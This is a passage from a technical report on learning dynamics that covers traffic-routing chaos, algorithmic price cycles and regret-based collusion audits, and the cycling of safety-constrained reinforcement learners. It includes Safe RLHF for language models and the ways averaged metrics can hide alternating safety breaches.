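When $h$ is quadratic, average harm differs from the harm at average behaviour by the coefficient of $x^2$ times the variance of $x_t$. Average harm therefore depends not only on average behaviour but also on how much behaviour varies, which a chart of average behaviour doesn't show. An operator can avoid this error by recording harm directly, but harm often appears late or in someone else's records, so dashboards tend to track behaviour instead.

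### Two roads and one learning rule

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, studied a case in which the average conduct is exactly right but the harm can be twice what it should be. Each day a very large number of drivers choose between two roads. The total traffic is $N$, and a fraction $x$ takes the first road. Journey times are proportional to traffic, $\alpha N x$ on the first road and $\beta N(1-x)$ on the second, in units that make $\alpha+\beta=1$. The two times are equal when $x=\beta$. This split is the only equilibrium, usually written $b$, and it also minimises drivers' total travel time. Any extra delay therefore comes from traffic shifting between the roads, not from a bad equilibrium.

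All drivers learn by multiplicative weights. Each day they multiply the probability of taking each road by $(1-\epsilon)$ raised to the power of that road's last journey time, then rescale. Since the first road takes $N(x-b)$ longer than the second, one update multiplies the odds $x/(1-x)$ by $e^{-a(x-b)}$, where $a=N\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$ combines the amount of traffic with the speed of learning. Solving for the new fraction gives

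$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}} .$$

Near the equilibrium, a small excess $d$ on the first road becomes $\left(1-ab(1-b)\right)d$ the next day. If $a$ is small, the excess shrinks. If $a$ exceeds $2/(b(1-b))$, so many drivers switch at once that the other road ends up with an even larger excess. For two identical roads ($b=0.5$), this threshold is 8. Because $a$ grows with $N$, enough extra traffic can destabilise a system that always used to settle, however small the learning rate is.

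If $a=10$, $b=0.5$ and 45% of traffic starts on the first road, that road's share over the next six days is 57%, 39%, 66%, 29%, 77% and 18%. From about the tenth day on, it alternates between 85.5% and 14.5%. If the journey takes 30 minutes at equilibrium, the two patterns compare as follows.

| | Steady 50:50 split | Alternating traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Average share on the first road | 50% | 50% |
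| Journey time on the busier road | 30 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Journey time on the quieter road | 30 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time on each road, averaged over days | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time per driver, averaged over drivers and days | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

Even a sensor that timed each road would miss the problem, because each road is slow one day and fast the next. The drivers fare worse than the roads' averages suggest because 85.5% of them are on the slow road every day. The average cost is about 1.50 times the equilibrium cost. In general, Chotibut and colleagues show that the ratio is

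$$1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)} .$$

For identical roads it approaches 2, the worst possible value, as $a$ grows and nearly everyone crowds onto the same road each day.

The average share equals $b$ for the same reason that the averages settled in matching pennies. Each update subtracts $a(x-b)$ from the logarithm of the odds. Adding up the updates over $T$ days gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x_t-b=\frac{1}{aT}\left[\ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}-\ln\frac{x_T}{1-x_T}\right].$$

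The path stays away from 0 and 1, which keeps the bracket bounded, so the right-hand side tends to zero.

If the roads differ, more traffic eventually leads to chaos. With $b=0.7$, the equilibrium loses its stability at about $a=9.5$. As $a$ rises further, traffic first alternates between two values, then repeats every four days, and later follows no repeating pattern. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any $b$ other than 0.5 and large enough $a$, the map has a cycle of length three. A theorem that Li and Yorke published in 1975 implies that it then has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other but always separate. The average share is still exactly $b$ in every cycle and, in the long run, from every starting point strictly between 0 and 1, so a plot of the average would look the same for a stable system,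 a two-day cycle and chaos.

### What regret shows here

Regret does expose this problem. A driver who had kept to either road would have averaged 30 minutes instead of 45, so regret is 15 minutes a day. Chotibut and colleagues prove that average regret in this model equals $N$ times the variance of $x$. In the zero-sum games of the previous section, regret per round could vanish while the policies kept cycling. Here regret stays high even though the average policy is at equilibrium, so an operator cannot infer low regret from a normal-looking average.

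The usual way to guarantee low regret is to reduce the learning rate over time. With a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ and two roads, regret per round is at most $(M+1)\sqrt{\ln 2}/\sqrt{T}$, where $M$ is the worst possible journey time. This bound tends to zero, but $M$ grows with the traffic. Chotibut and colleagues estimate that in a city the size of New York, the bound might take hundreds of years to become small enough to be useful. If traffic grows as fast as the square root of the number of days, it offsets the falling learning rate, and the system can stay chaotic forever.

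*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends these results to a wide class of regularized learners, and the average again converges exactly to equilibrium. The paper also identifies games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so whether traffic settles depends on where it starts. An engineer who disturbed such a system slightly and watched it recover could wrongly conclude that it was safe from chaos.

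However, the form of the update matters. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared the rule above, which multiplies each probability by $(1-\epsilon)^C$ (the exponential rule), with a similar one that multiplies it by $1-\epsilon C$ (the linear rule), where $C$ is the cost. With two agents, two identical roads and a very high learning rate, the exponential rule can fall into a two-step cycle. The linear rule converges in every congestion game with finitely many agents, at any constant learning rate that keeps $1-\epsilon C$ positive. That condition limits the learning rate more tightly as costs rise, so it rules out the combination of heavy traffic and fast learning that causes the problem described above.

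The model assumes that every driver reacts at the same moment to the same information. Human drivers don't do this, but software comes closer. In simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan, which Chotibut and colleagues cite, 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a common variant failed to settle and did worse than a naive greedy rule.

### Price cycles

Pricing software can also produce cycles, but there the average may be more informative than a snapshot. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each available price given the rival's current one. Each seller mostly chose the price with the highest estimated value and sometimes tried others to learn. The sellers took turns setting prices, and each aimed only to maximise its own profit.

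When few prices were available, the sellers often settled on a high price and punished any undercutting. With more prices to choose from, they increasingly fell into Edgeworth cycles, which also occur in petrol markets. In these cycles, sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them jumps back to a high price. Klein found that the cycles raised the average price above the competitive level, even though they were generally not an equilibrium. An inspector who looked at almost any single moment would see sellers competing and prices falling, but averaging prices over a whole cycle would show that customers were paying too much.

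Researchers disagree about whether real sellers behave like this. Klein calls the simulation a proof of concept and thinks firms are unlikely to use pure Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports no evidence that the method is especially important or widespread in pricing. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm.

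Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports an event study of an actual market, comparing prices before and after online merchants adopted automatic repricing tools. Adopters cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. The tools' suppliers then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a merchant adopted such a strategy.

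In the economic model that best fits Musolff's data, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price, but this is a prediction, not a measurement. Cycles were still relatively rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one merchant using a repricing tool. People designed the resetting rules, so these cycles don't require learning. Fixed rules that respond to recent events are enough, as with the students playing rock-paper-scissors.

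### Auditing sellers by their regret

High prices that algorithms reach without communicating are hard to prosecute, because US courts generally require evidence that competitors agreed to fix prices. Many economists define collusion by the presence of a scheme that punishes competitors for undercutting, but *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices in a way that tests for such punishment can miss.

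Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators look at the seller's price records instead. Their test asks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. If $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in round $t$, and $p_t$ is the price the seller posted, its calibrated regret (also known as swap regret) is

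$$\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\right],$$

where the rule $\sigma$ assigns a replacement to each price. This is stricter than ordinary regret, which considers only a single replacement for the whole record. In the four-action game of the previous section, in which two players always chose B together or D together, ordinary regret was −1/6. Calibrated regret is 1/3, because one rule can replace B with A and D with C.

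Hartline and colleagues use an example with two sellers to show why the difference matters. Their unit costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, the second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

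The first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so the seller's ordinary regret is slightly negative and it passes that test. But if the seller had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and kept the discount, it would have earned 0.191. Its calibrated regret is therefore positive and would be detectable in a long enough record.

To run the audit, a regulator has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not post. This is possible if the pricing algorithm randomises and the record includes the probability of each price. The regulator can then get an unbiased estimate for every price by giving more weight to sales made at rarely used prices. The original method required sellers to use every price with some probability in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped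 this requirement. For prices that a seller never uses, the regulator assumes the most unfavourable sales figures that fit the record.

If the exact probabilities are missing, the auditor can pool the prices from a window of time and use their frequencies instead. This works only if the policy changes little within the window, as it would with a low learning rate. The result also applies to a particular record, not to the algorithm that produced it. If a seller tossed a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one and got the competitive one, the audit by Hartline and colleagues would not flag the seller.

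The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs. If the auditor knows only a range, a seller passes the audit as long as its regret is low for some cost in that range. In simulations, Q-learning sellers that had converged on high prices showed high regret when the auditor used a narrow, accurate range. They showed low regret when the range extended far above their true cost, because their prices would have been reasonable for a seller with higher costs. The method needs a lot of data, so it is best suited to online markets with frequent sales.

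### High prices when one seller passes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that prices can stay high even if one of two sellers has no regret of either kind. In the paper's main model, production costs nothing, prices range up to 1, and each buyer takes the cheaper product. Competition would push prices almost to zero, while a monopolist would charge 1.

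Suppose the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the second draws a new price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the first seller charges $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1-p$, so it earns $p(1-p)$ on average. The algorithm learns to charge $p=1/2$, which maximizes this average. The first seller then earns 1/4 per round on average, and the second earns 1/8, from the rounds in which it is cheaper. Buyers pay 3/8 on average. The second seller ignores everything the first one does, so it cannot be making threats.

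It can do better with a different distribution. Let it choose prices so that the probability of exceeding $p$ is $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ between $1/e$ and 1. The first seller then earns $1/e$ whatever price it charges in this range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution is enough to make it prefer a price just below 1. The second seller undercuts that price in most rounds and earns

$$\int_{1/e}^{1}r\cdot\frac{1}{e\,r^2}\,dr=\frac{1}{e}.$$

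Buyers pay $2/e$ on average, or about 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure numerically, using grids of up to 200 prices. They also proved that both sellers' profits stay well above the competitive level if the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the second earns at least as much as it would by setting prices uniformly at random.

Hartline and colleagues replied in their 2025 paper that the second seller would fail their audit. In the uniform example, it earned 1/8 per round and could have earned almost 1/2 by always charging slightly less than the first seller. They add that the two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while prices stay high. They also show that ordinary regret is too weak a test, by constructing a market in which both sellers pass it and still charge high prices for a constant fraction of the rounds.

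The reply is convincing if the regulator audits every seller, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about what the second seller did wrong. Regret is calculated as if the first seller's prices would have stayed the same, when its algorithm would have followed any undercutting downwards. Against a first seller with no calibrated regret, a well-chosen fixed distribution is close to the most profitable strategy, so a seller that looks ahead has a good reason to accept a poor regret score. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats. Hartline, Long and Zhang already regard this kind of foresight as a problem, and would exclude algorithms that learn how their competitors respond. In either case, one agent's low regret is not evidence that its market is working well.

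### When cycling helps

A cycle can also be better than the equilibrium it replaces. Kleinberg, Ligett, Piliouras and Tardos (2011) studied a game where three players have two actions each and learning does not converge. According to Chotibut and colleagues, play approached states with higher total welfare than any Nash equilibrium.

Shapley's game from the previous section shows how this can happen. At equilibrium, all nine combinations of actions are equally likely and neither player scores in three of them, so together they average two-thirds of a point per round. The cycle under fictitious play uses only the other six, so one player or the other scores in every round. Their joint score rises by half because the cycle coordinates their actions, which independent random choices cannot do.

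If harm is instead concave, so that its graph bends downwards, Jensen's inequality reverses and swings reduce the average harm. For example, if the people choosing between two places wanted company instead of an empty road, the same alternation between 85.5% and 14.5% would benefit them, because it would raise the share of others whom the average person meets from 50% to 75%.

The same swings can help one group and hurt another. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and buyers purchase $1-p$ units at price $p$. Their benefit beyond what they pay is $(1-p)^2/2$, and the seller earns $p(1-p)$. At a steady price of 0.4, buyers gain 0.18 and the seller earns 0.24. If the price alternates between 0.2 and 0.6, the average price is still 0.4, but buyers gain 0.20 on average because they buy more when the price is low. The seller's average earnings fall to 0.20. An operator who detected the price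 cycle but did not measure each side's outcome would not know which side it hurt.

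## Safety limits met on average and broken in alternate periods

A learning agent's policy can cycle even when the agent has an explicit safety limit, and the usual way of enforcing the limit can start a cycle. Training software raises and lowers a penalty for breaches while the agent learns, so the agent adapts to a penalty that depends on its own behaviour. The policy can therefore cycle even when no other agent is present.

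### How a penalty makes the policy cycle

Researchers usually model such an agent with a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for every step. The constrained version adds a safety score for every step. Let $V_r^{\pi}$ be the expected total reward over one episode (one run of the task) under policy $\pi$, $V_u^{\pi}$ the expected total safety score, and $c$ the lowest acceptable score. The problem is then

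$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_u^{\pi}\ge c .$$

Most practical algorithms replace the limit with a penalty. They work with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^{\pi}+\lambda\,(V_u^{\pi}-c),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and look for the policy that maximises it and the penalty rate $\lambda$ that minimises it. This makes training a zero-sum game between the policy and the penalty. In the standard "primal-dual" algorithm, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, one round consists of

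$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)},\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\left[\lambda_k-\eta\,(V_u^{\pi_k}-c)\right]_+ .$$

Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected remaining reward plus $\lambda_k$ times the expected remaining safety score after action $a$ in state $s$, and $[z]_+$ is the larger of $z$ and zero. The policy update uses multiplicative weights. The penalty rises after a breach and falls when the policy is safer than it needs to be.

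A small example shows the cycle. Suppose an agent gets more work done by taking unsafe shortcuts, and each extra percentage point of unsafe actions is worth one unit of reward. If $x$ is the percentage of unsafe actions and the limit is 1%, the Lagrangian is $x-\lambda(x-1)$. Shortcuts pay if $\lambda$ is below 1 and cost more than they earn if it is above 1. If the policy moves first in each round, the updates are

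$$x'=x+\eta(1-\lambda),\qquad \lambda'=\lambda+\eta(x'-1).$$

With $\eta=1$, an agent that starts exactly at the limit with no penalty goes through these six rounds and then repeats them.

| Round | Unsafe actions | Breach (percentage points) | Penalty after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1% | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0% | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

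Round 1 has no penalty, so the policy becomes riskier and breaches the limit. The penalty rises to 1, which only cancels the gain from shortcuts, so the policy doesn't change and breaches the limit again. At a penalty of 2, the policy becomes safer and reaches the limit in round 3. The penalty falls only when the policy is safer than the limit requires, so it stays at 2 and the policy overshoots to 0%. After two rounds of the policy being safer than required, the penalty is back to zero and the cycle restarts.

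These are the matching-pennies updates from earlier, with $x-1$ and $\lambda-1$ in place of the two players' leans towards heads. Smaller steps slow the cycle, but the unsafe share still swings between roughly 0% and 2%.

As in matching pennies, the average settles all the same, here at 1%. Adding up the penalty updates gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-1)=\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta},$$

so the penalty is itself a running total of breaches minus excess caution. (Whenever the floor at zero takes effect, the sum on the left is smaller than the right-hand side, so the average is at least as safe.)

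### Weak and strong regret

Whether such an agent has kept to its limit depends on how one adds up the breaches. Over $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, the weak and strong regret for the limit are

$$R_{\text{weak}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(c-V_u^{\pi_k}\right),\qquad R_{\text{strong}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[c-V_u^{\pi_k}\right]_+ .$$

Weak regret allows error cancellation, meaning that enough caution in one period offsets a breach in another. Strong regret counts only the breaches, so caution in other periods does not reduce the total.

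Suppose the limit is 1% and an agent's unsafe share alternates daily between 0% and 2%. After 100 days, the agent has been one percentage point below the limit on 50 days and one point above it on the other 50. Weak regret, the sum of the signed differences, is zero, while strong regret, the sum of only the positive differences, is 50 percentage-point-days. After 1,000 days, weak regret is still zero and strong regret is 500. Strong regret per day stays at half a percentage point as long as the pattern continues, but weak regret doesn't show the violations.

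Müller and colleagues also define both versions of regret for reward, comparing each policy with the best one that respects the limit. An unsafe policy can earn more than that benchmark, so its extra reward can cancel the reward lost to excess caution. If reward rises with unsafe actions as in the example above, the alternating agent has zero weak regret for both reward and safety.

A bound on strong regret also limits how often serious breaches can occur. If strong regret totals $R$, at most $R/\varepsilon$ episodes can breach the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. If it grows sublinearly (more slowly than the number of episodes), the share of such episodes shrinks to zero, which no bound on weak regret guarantees.

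### An algorithm without error cancellation

Efroni and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that every known guarantee for primal-dual algorithms used the weak measure, and they left open whether any such algorithm could achieve sublinear strong regret. Methods based on linear programming already achieved strong regret growing as $\sqrt{K}$, but developers prefer primal-dual methods for large problems because they need less computation and work with many forms of policy. Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear strong regret. An algorithm published shortly before theirs needed exponential running time. Müller's algorithm adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a quadratic term in the penalty, a form of the regularization covered in the next section.

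The bound that Müller and colleagues proved is weak in practice. Strong regret over $K$ episodes grows at most as $K^{0.93}$, times a constant that depends on the problem. If that constant is 1, the bound on the average breach falls to a little over a third of its initial value after a million episodes, and to a tenth only after on the order of $10^{14}$. They think a tighter analysis may be possible.

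Their experiments are more encouraging. They generated a random decision process with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the safety score conflict with the reward, because otherwise a policy can easily satisfy both and no cycle appears. They ran the standard algorithm and the new one with six settings each and reported the best. The standard algorithm kept breaching the limit throughout, while the new algorithm's swings died down. But the standard algorithm did better on weak regret, so a developer who compared the two on signed averages would have picked the less safe one. The settings that the theory recommends showed a benefit only after many episodes, so Müller and colleagues chose the settings for the published curves by experiment.

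No algorithm can guarantee safety in every episode without further assumptions, because an agent that doesn't know its environment has to try an unsafe action at least once to learn that it is unsafe. Müller and colleagues therefore claim approximate safety in most episodes, and note that training against a slightly stricter limit gives strict safety in most episodes.

### Overshoot in simulated robots

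The same cycles appear with neural-network policies. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost for touching hazards. With the ordinary penalty update, costs in most environments either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. In one task with a four-legged robot, cost and penalty oscillated throughout training, and the penalty lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the table above.

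To compare methods, Stooke and colleagues added up only the positive breaches over training, as in strong regret. This revealed differences that a signed total would have hidden.

They explain the lag with control theory. The ordinary penalty is an integral controller, which responds to accumulated error rather than current error. They added one term proportional to the current breach and another that responds to rising costs. The three terms together make a PID controller, the standard design in industrial control. In the small example, adding half of the current breach to the running total changes the sequence of unsafe shares from 2%, 2%, 1%, 0%, 0%, 1% to 2%, 1.5%, 0.75%, 0.63%, 0.94%, 1.16%. The new sequence closes in on the limit. In the robot tasks, the proportional term damped most oscillations and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings.

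Stooke and colleagues also found that making the penalty adjust faster shrank the oscillations and eventually removed them, but at high speeds the penalty jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Müller and colleagues found that changing the learning rate altered the speed of the policy's cycles but not their size. The results probably differ because the algorithm Müller and colleagues tested uses a single rate for the policy and the penalty, while Stooke and colleagues changed only the penalty's rate. In the small example, quadrupling only the penalty's rate would halve the swings in the unsafe share, provided the steps are small.

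Theory has tended to recommend a penalty that changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that earlier convergence proofs relied on this, and that the agent can go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but an agent that learns while deployed would be running those policies on real tasks.

### Guarantees for a mixture and the policy deployed

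The usual theorem for standard primal-dual algorithms applies to the mixture policy, which draws one past policy at random. After enough rounds, the mixture's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable and its expected safety score is at least $c-\varepsilon$. In the six-round example, the mixture meets the 1% limit exactly, but it has a one-in-three chance of drawing a policy with 2% unsafe actions. A developer who deploys the final policy instead gets 2%, 1% or 0% unsafe actions, depending on when training stopped.

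Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in a small experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. The standard algorithm was still oscillating at the end, and its final policy broke the limit. A regularized version oscillated at first and then settled, with slightly less reward. A version with optimistic updates, explained in the next section, hardly oscillated and got the most reward. The PID controller also avoided oscillation, but it lost a great deal of reward, which it had not done in the robot tasks. The experiment used the same step size for every method, so it is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned controller would do.

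They also proved that the final policies of both their methods converge, and that aiming for a slightly stricter limit removes the remaining breach. Their proofs cover a single limit. Müller and colleagues extended the regularized approach to several limits, but with a slower guaranteed rate.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved the rates considerably. Its algorithm also rewards randomness and regularises the penalty. In one form, the algorithm solves the policy problem almost completely before each change in the penalty. In its simpler form, it makes one policy update per penalty update, as the standard algorithm does. At the end, it fixes the penalty and optimises the policy against it once more, producing a single policy to deploy. The table compares bounds on the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed for a final policy within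 $\varepsilon$ of the target, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Limits covered by the proof | Bound grows as | Extra work to halve $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | One | $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ | 64 times |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, policy problem solved each time | Several | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 4 times |
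| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per round | Several | $1/\varepsilon^{5}$ | 32 times |
| The same, with a good starting policy | Several | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times |

With $n$ policy updates per round and a good start, the exponent is $2+3/2^n$. Going from one update to three lowers it from 3.5 to 2.375, three quarters of the way to its limit of 2.

Many earlier results of this kind assumed that an episode could begin in any state, which few real tasks allow. Lu and colleagues drop that assumption, but they still need some policy to meet every limit with a margin (Slater's condition). The smaller the margin, the larger the penalty may have to become. Their main theorems also assume that the algorithm can compute each policy's value exactly and that the problem is small enough to list every state. An extension covers larger problems if a linear function of known features approximates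 the values closely. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work, so the theorems do not yet apply to an agent built on a language model.

### Language models trained with a safety limit

Developers have nevertheless used the same kind of penalty on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to produce responses that people prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and used the judgements to train a reward model and a cost model. The cost model $C$ gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

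Their stated goal was $C\le 0$ for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, so they replaced it with a limit on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(y,x)\right]+d\le 0,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response, and $d$ a setting that makes the limit stricter or looser. This lets errors cancel between responses as well as between periods. If harmful responses scored 4, harmless ones scored −1 and $d$ were zero, a model that answered harmfully one time in five would meet the limit exactly. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the stricter definition, under which a response is safe only if its own score is at or below zero.

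Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds with this method. On their test prompts, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. They also compared one round of the adjustable penalty with seven fixed weightings of cost against reward, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and moderate weights did worse than the adjustable penalty.

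The 2.45% was measured on the final model, so it doesn't depend on any guarantee about averages. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because from the second round on the researchers also attacked the model by hand and added the successful prompts to its training. It also doesn't show how steady the model was during training. Dai and colleagues plotted the penalty against a moving average of the cost, which would smooth out short swings.

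Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the guarantees for standard safe RLHF updates also cover only the average, not the last model. RLHF normally includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting version, which gives the policy's side of the problem a clear optimum. The penalty's side remains linear, however, and Li and colleagues note that the last model can still fail to converge. They propose an optimistic update and prove that it converges if one can choose response probabilities freely. For a model with a fixed architecture, they prove only that training ends near the best policy, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the architecture can represent.

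Other successors change the limit or how they enforce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) observes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. It replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, which removes the feedback between penalty and policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

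If a developer trains a model once and then freezes it, cycling during training matters only if the developer happens to keep an unsafe version, which tests before release can catch. If training continues after deployment, users interact with every version, including those from the unsafe half of a cycle.

### Tasks that need switching

For some limits, however, switching between policies is a legitimate way to comply. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must watch two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From a site it can stay or return to the base, and from the base it must go to one of the sites.

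No fixed weighting of the two sites leads the agent to the required behaviour. Suppose it earns 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step at the first site and $\lambda_2$ for each step at the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which is too much. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy stays forever at the site with that weight. If both are exactly 1, the required behaviour earns no more than any other.

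Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the weights keep changing while the agent works. They train one policy that takes the current weights as an extra input. During operation, each site's weight rises while the agent is behind on its required time there and falls while it is ahead. The weight thus tracks the shortfall, and when the shortfall gets large enough, the agent switches sites. They prove that the long-run shares of time meet the requirements with probability one, and that the average reward comes within a small margin of the best possible, which shrinks as the step size does.

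In the simulation, the agent's probability of staying at the first site jumped between 0 and 1. The share of time it spent there was never one third in any ten-step period, but averaged one third over the whole run. If the process had been stopped and the current policy kept, the agent would have ignored at least one requirement. In a harder version with four regions and minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

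The standard primal-dual algorithm also met the requirements on average in the simpler task, but more slowly. It had to relearn its policy after every change in the weights, and at one point it took about 8,000 updates to respond, while the shortfall kept growing. The agent with the weights as an input had already learned how to act at each setting. In this report's terms, its policy never changes, because the weights are part of its memory. An evaluator therefore has to test it across the whole range of weights to see what it will do.

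The agent can also meet both requirements without switching policies. If it chooses between its two options by a fair coin toss wherever it is, it spends a third of its time in each place. This policy can't be identified from the weights alone, because all policies tie at $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$. A small bonus for randomness breaks the tie in its favour, which is why the later regularized methods can find a single policy in cases where Calvo-Fullana and colleagues concluded that classical methods generally cannot.

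### When one period may offset another

Offsetting is acceptable if the harm depends only on the total. Wear on a robot's joints, electricity use and spending from a monthly budget come close to this. An agent that uses nothing one day and twice its daily allowance the next has stayed within its allowance for the two days. Offsetting fails if harm grows faster than exposure, as with the overloaded staff in the previous section, or if different people bear the harm on different days. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that hits a wall, which careful driving in the next episode cannot make up for.

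Even a limit on the total needs a stated period. If none of an agent's actions are unsafe for 90 days and 10% are unsafe for the next ten, it averages 1% over the 100 days, like the alternating agent, but its breaches add up to 90 percentage-point-days instead of 50. The floor at zero in the penalty update gives some protection against this pattern. Once the penalty reaches zero, more caution cannot lower it further, so it starts to rise on the first bad day.

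| The limit applies to | What may offset what | How to count breaches |
|---|---|---|
| The total over a stated period | Any day in the period against any other | Signed sum at the end of the period |
| The expected outcome of each policy used | Runs of the same policy against each other | Sum of positive parts over policies |
| The outcome of each run | Steps of the same run against each other | Number of runs over the limit |

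Strong regret belongs in the middle row, so an agent with zero strong regret can still exceed a limit in individual runs. Suppose the expected cost per run may not exceed 10, and under a certain policy 95% of runs cost 5 and the other 5% cost 105. The expected cost is exactly 10, which meets the limit, but one run in 20 costs more than ten times the limit.

To stay within a limit on each run, an agent has to track the cost it has accumulated so far in that run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this exact cost to the state the agent observes, and reduces the reward when the cost passes the limit. The same method can restrict the probability of exceeding the limit, or the average cost of the worst runs.

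What a penalty can achieve depends on its severity. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts its method with an earlier one by Sootla and colleagues, which leaves the reward unchanged until the agent exceeds its allowance and then sets it to minus infinity. No amount of reward can then justify a breach, and the aim is to avoid breaches with probability one. The 2026 method tracks nearly the same quantity but keeps the penalty bounded, which makes it possible to prove limits on total regret and total violation instead. Both methods require the cost to be known as it arises. An agent can count the money it spends during a task, but not the harm from a data leak that its operator discovers weeks later.

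## Learning methods whose current policy converges

The regularized and optimistic updates that steady a policy against its own safety penalty also work in games between agents. In games, an operator can also stop the learning and deploy the average policy, or each agent can play its own running average while it learns. Matching pennies shows how these remedies differ. As before, $x$ and $y$ are the amounts by which the two players' chances of heads exceed one half, the equilibrium is at $x=y=0$, and play starts at $x=0.4$, $y=0$ with a step size of $\eta=0.1$.

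### Stopping and deploying the average

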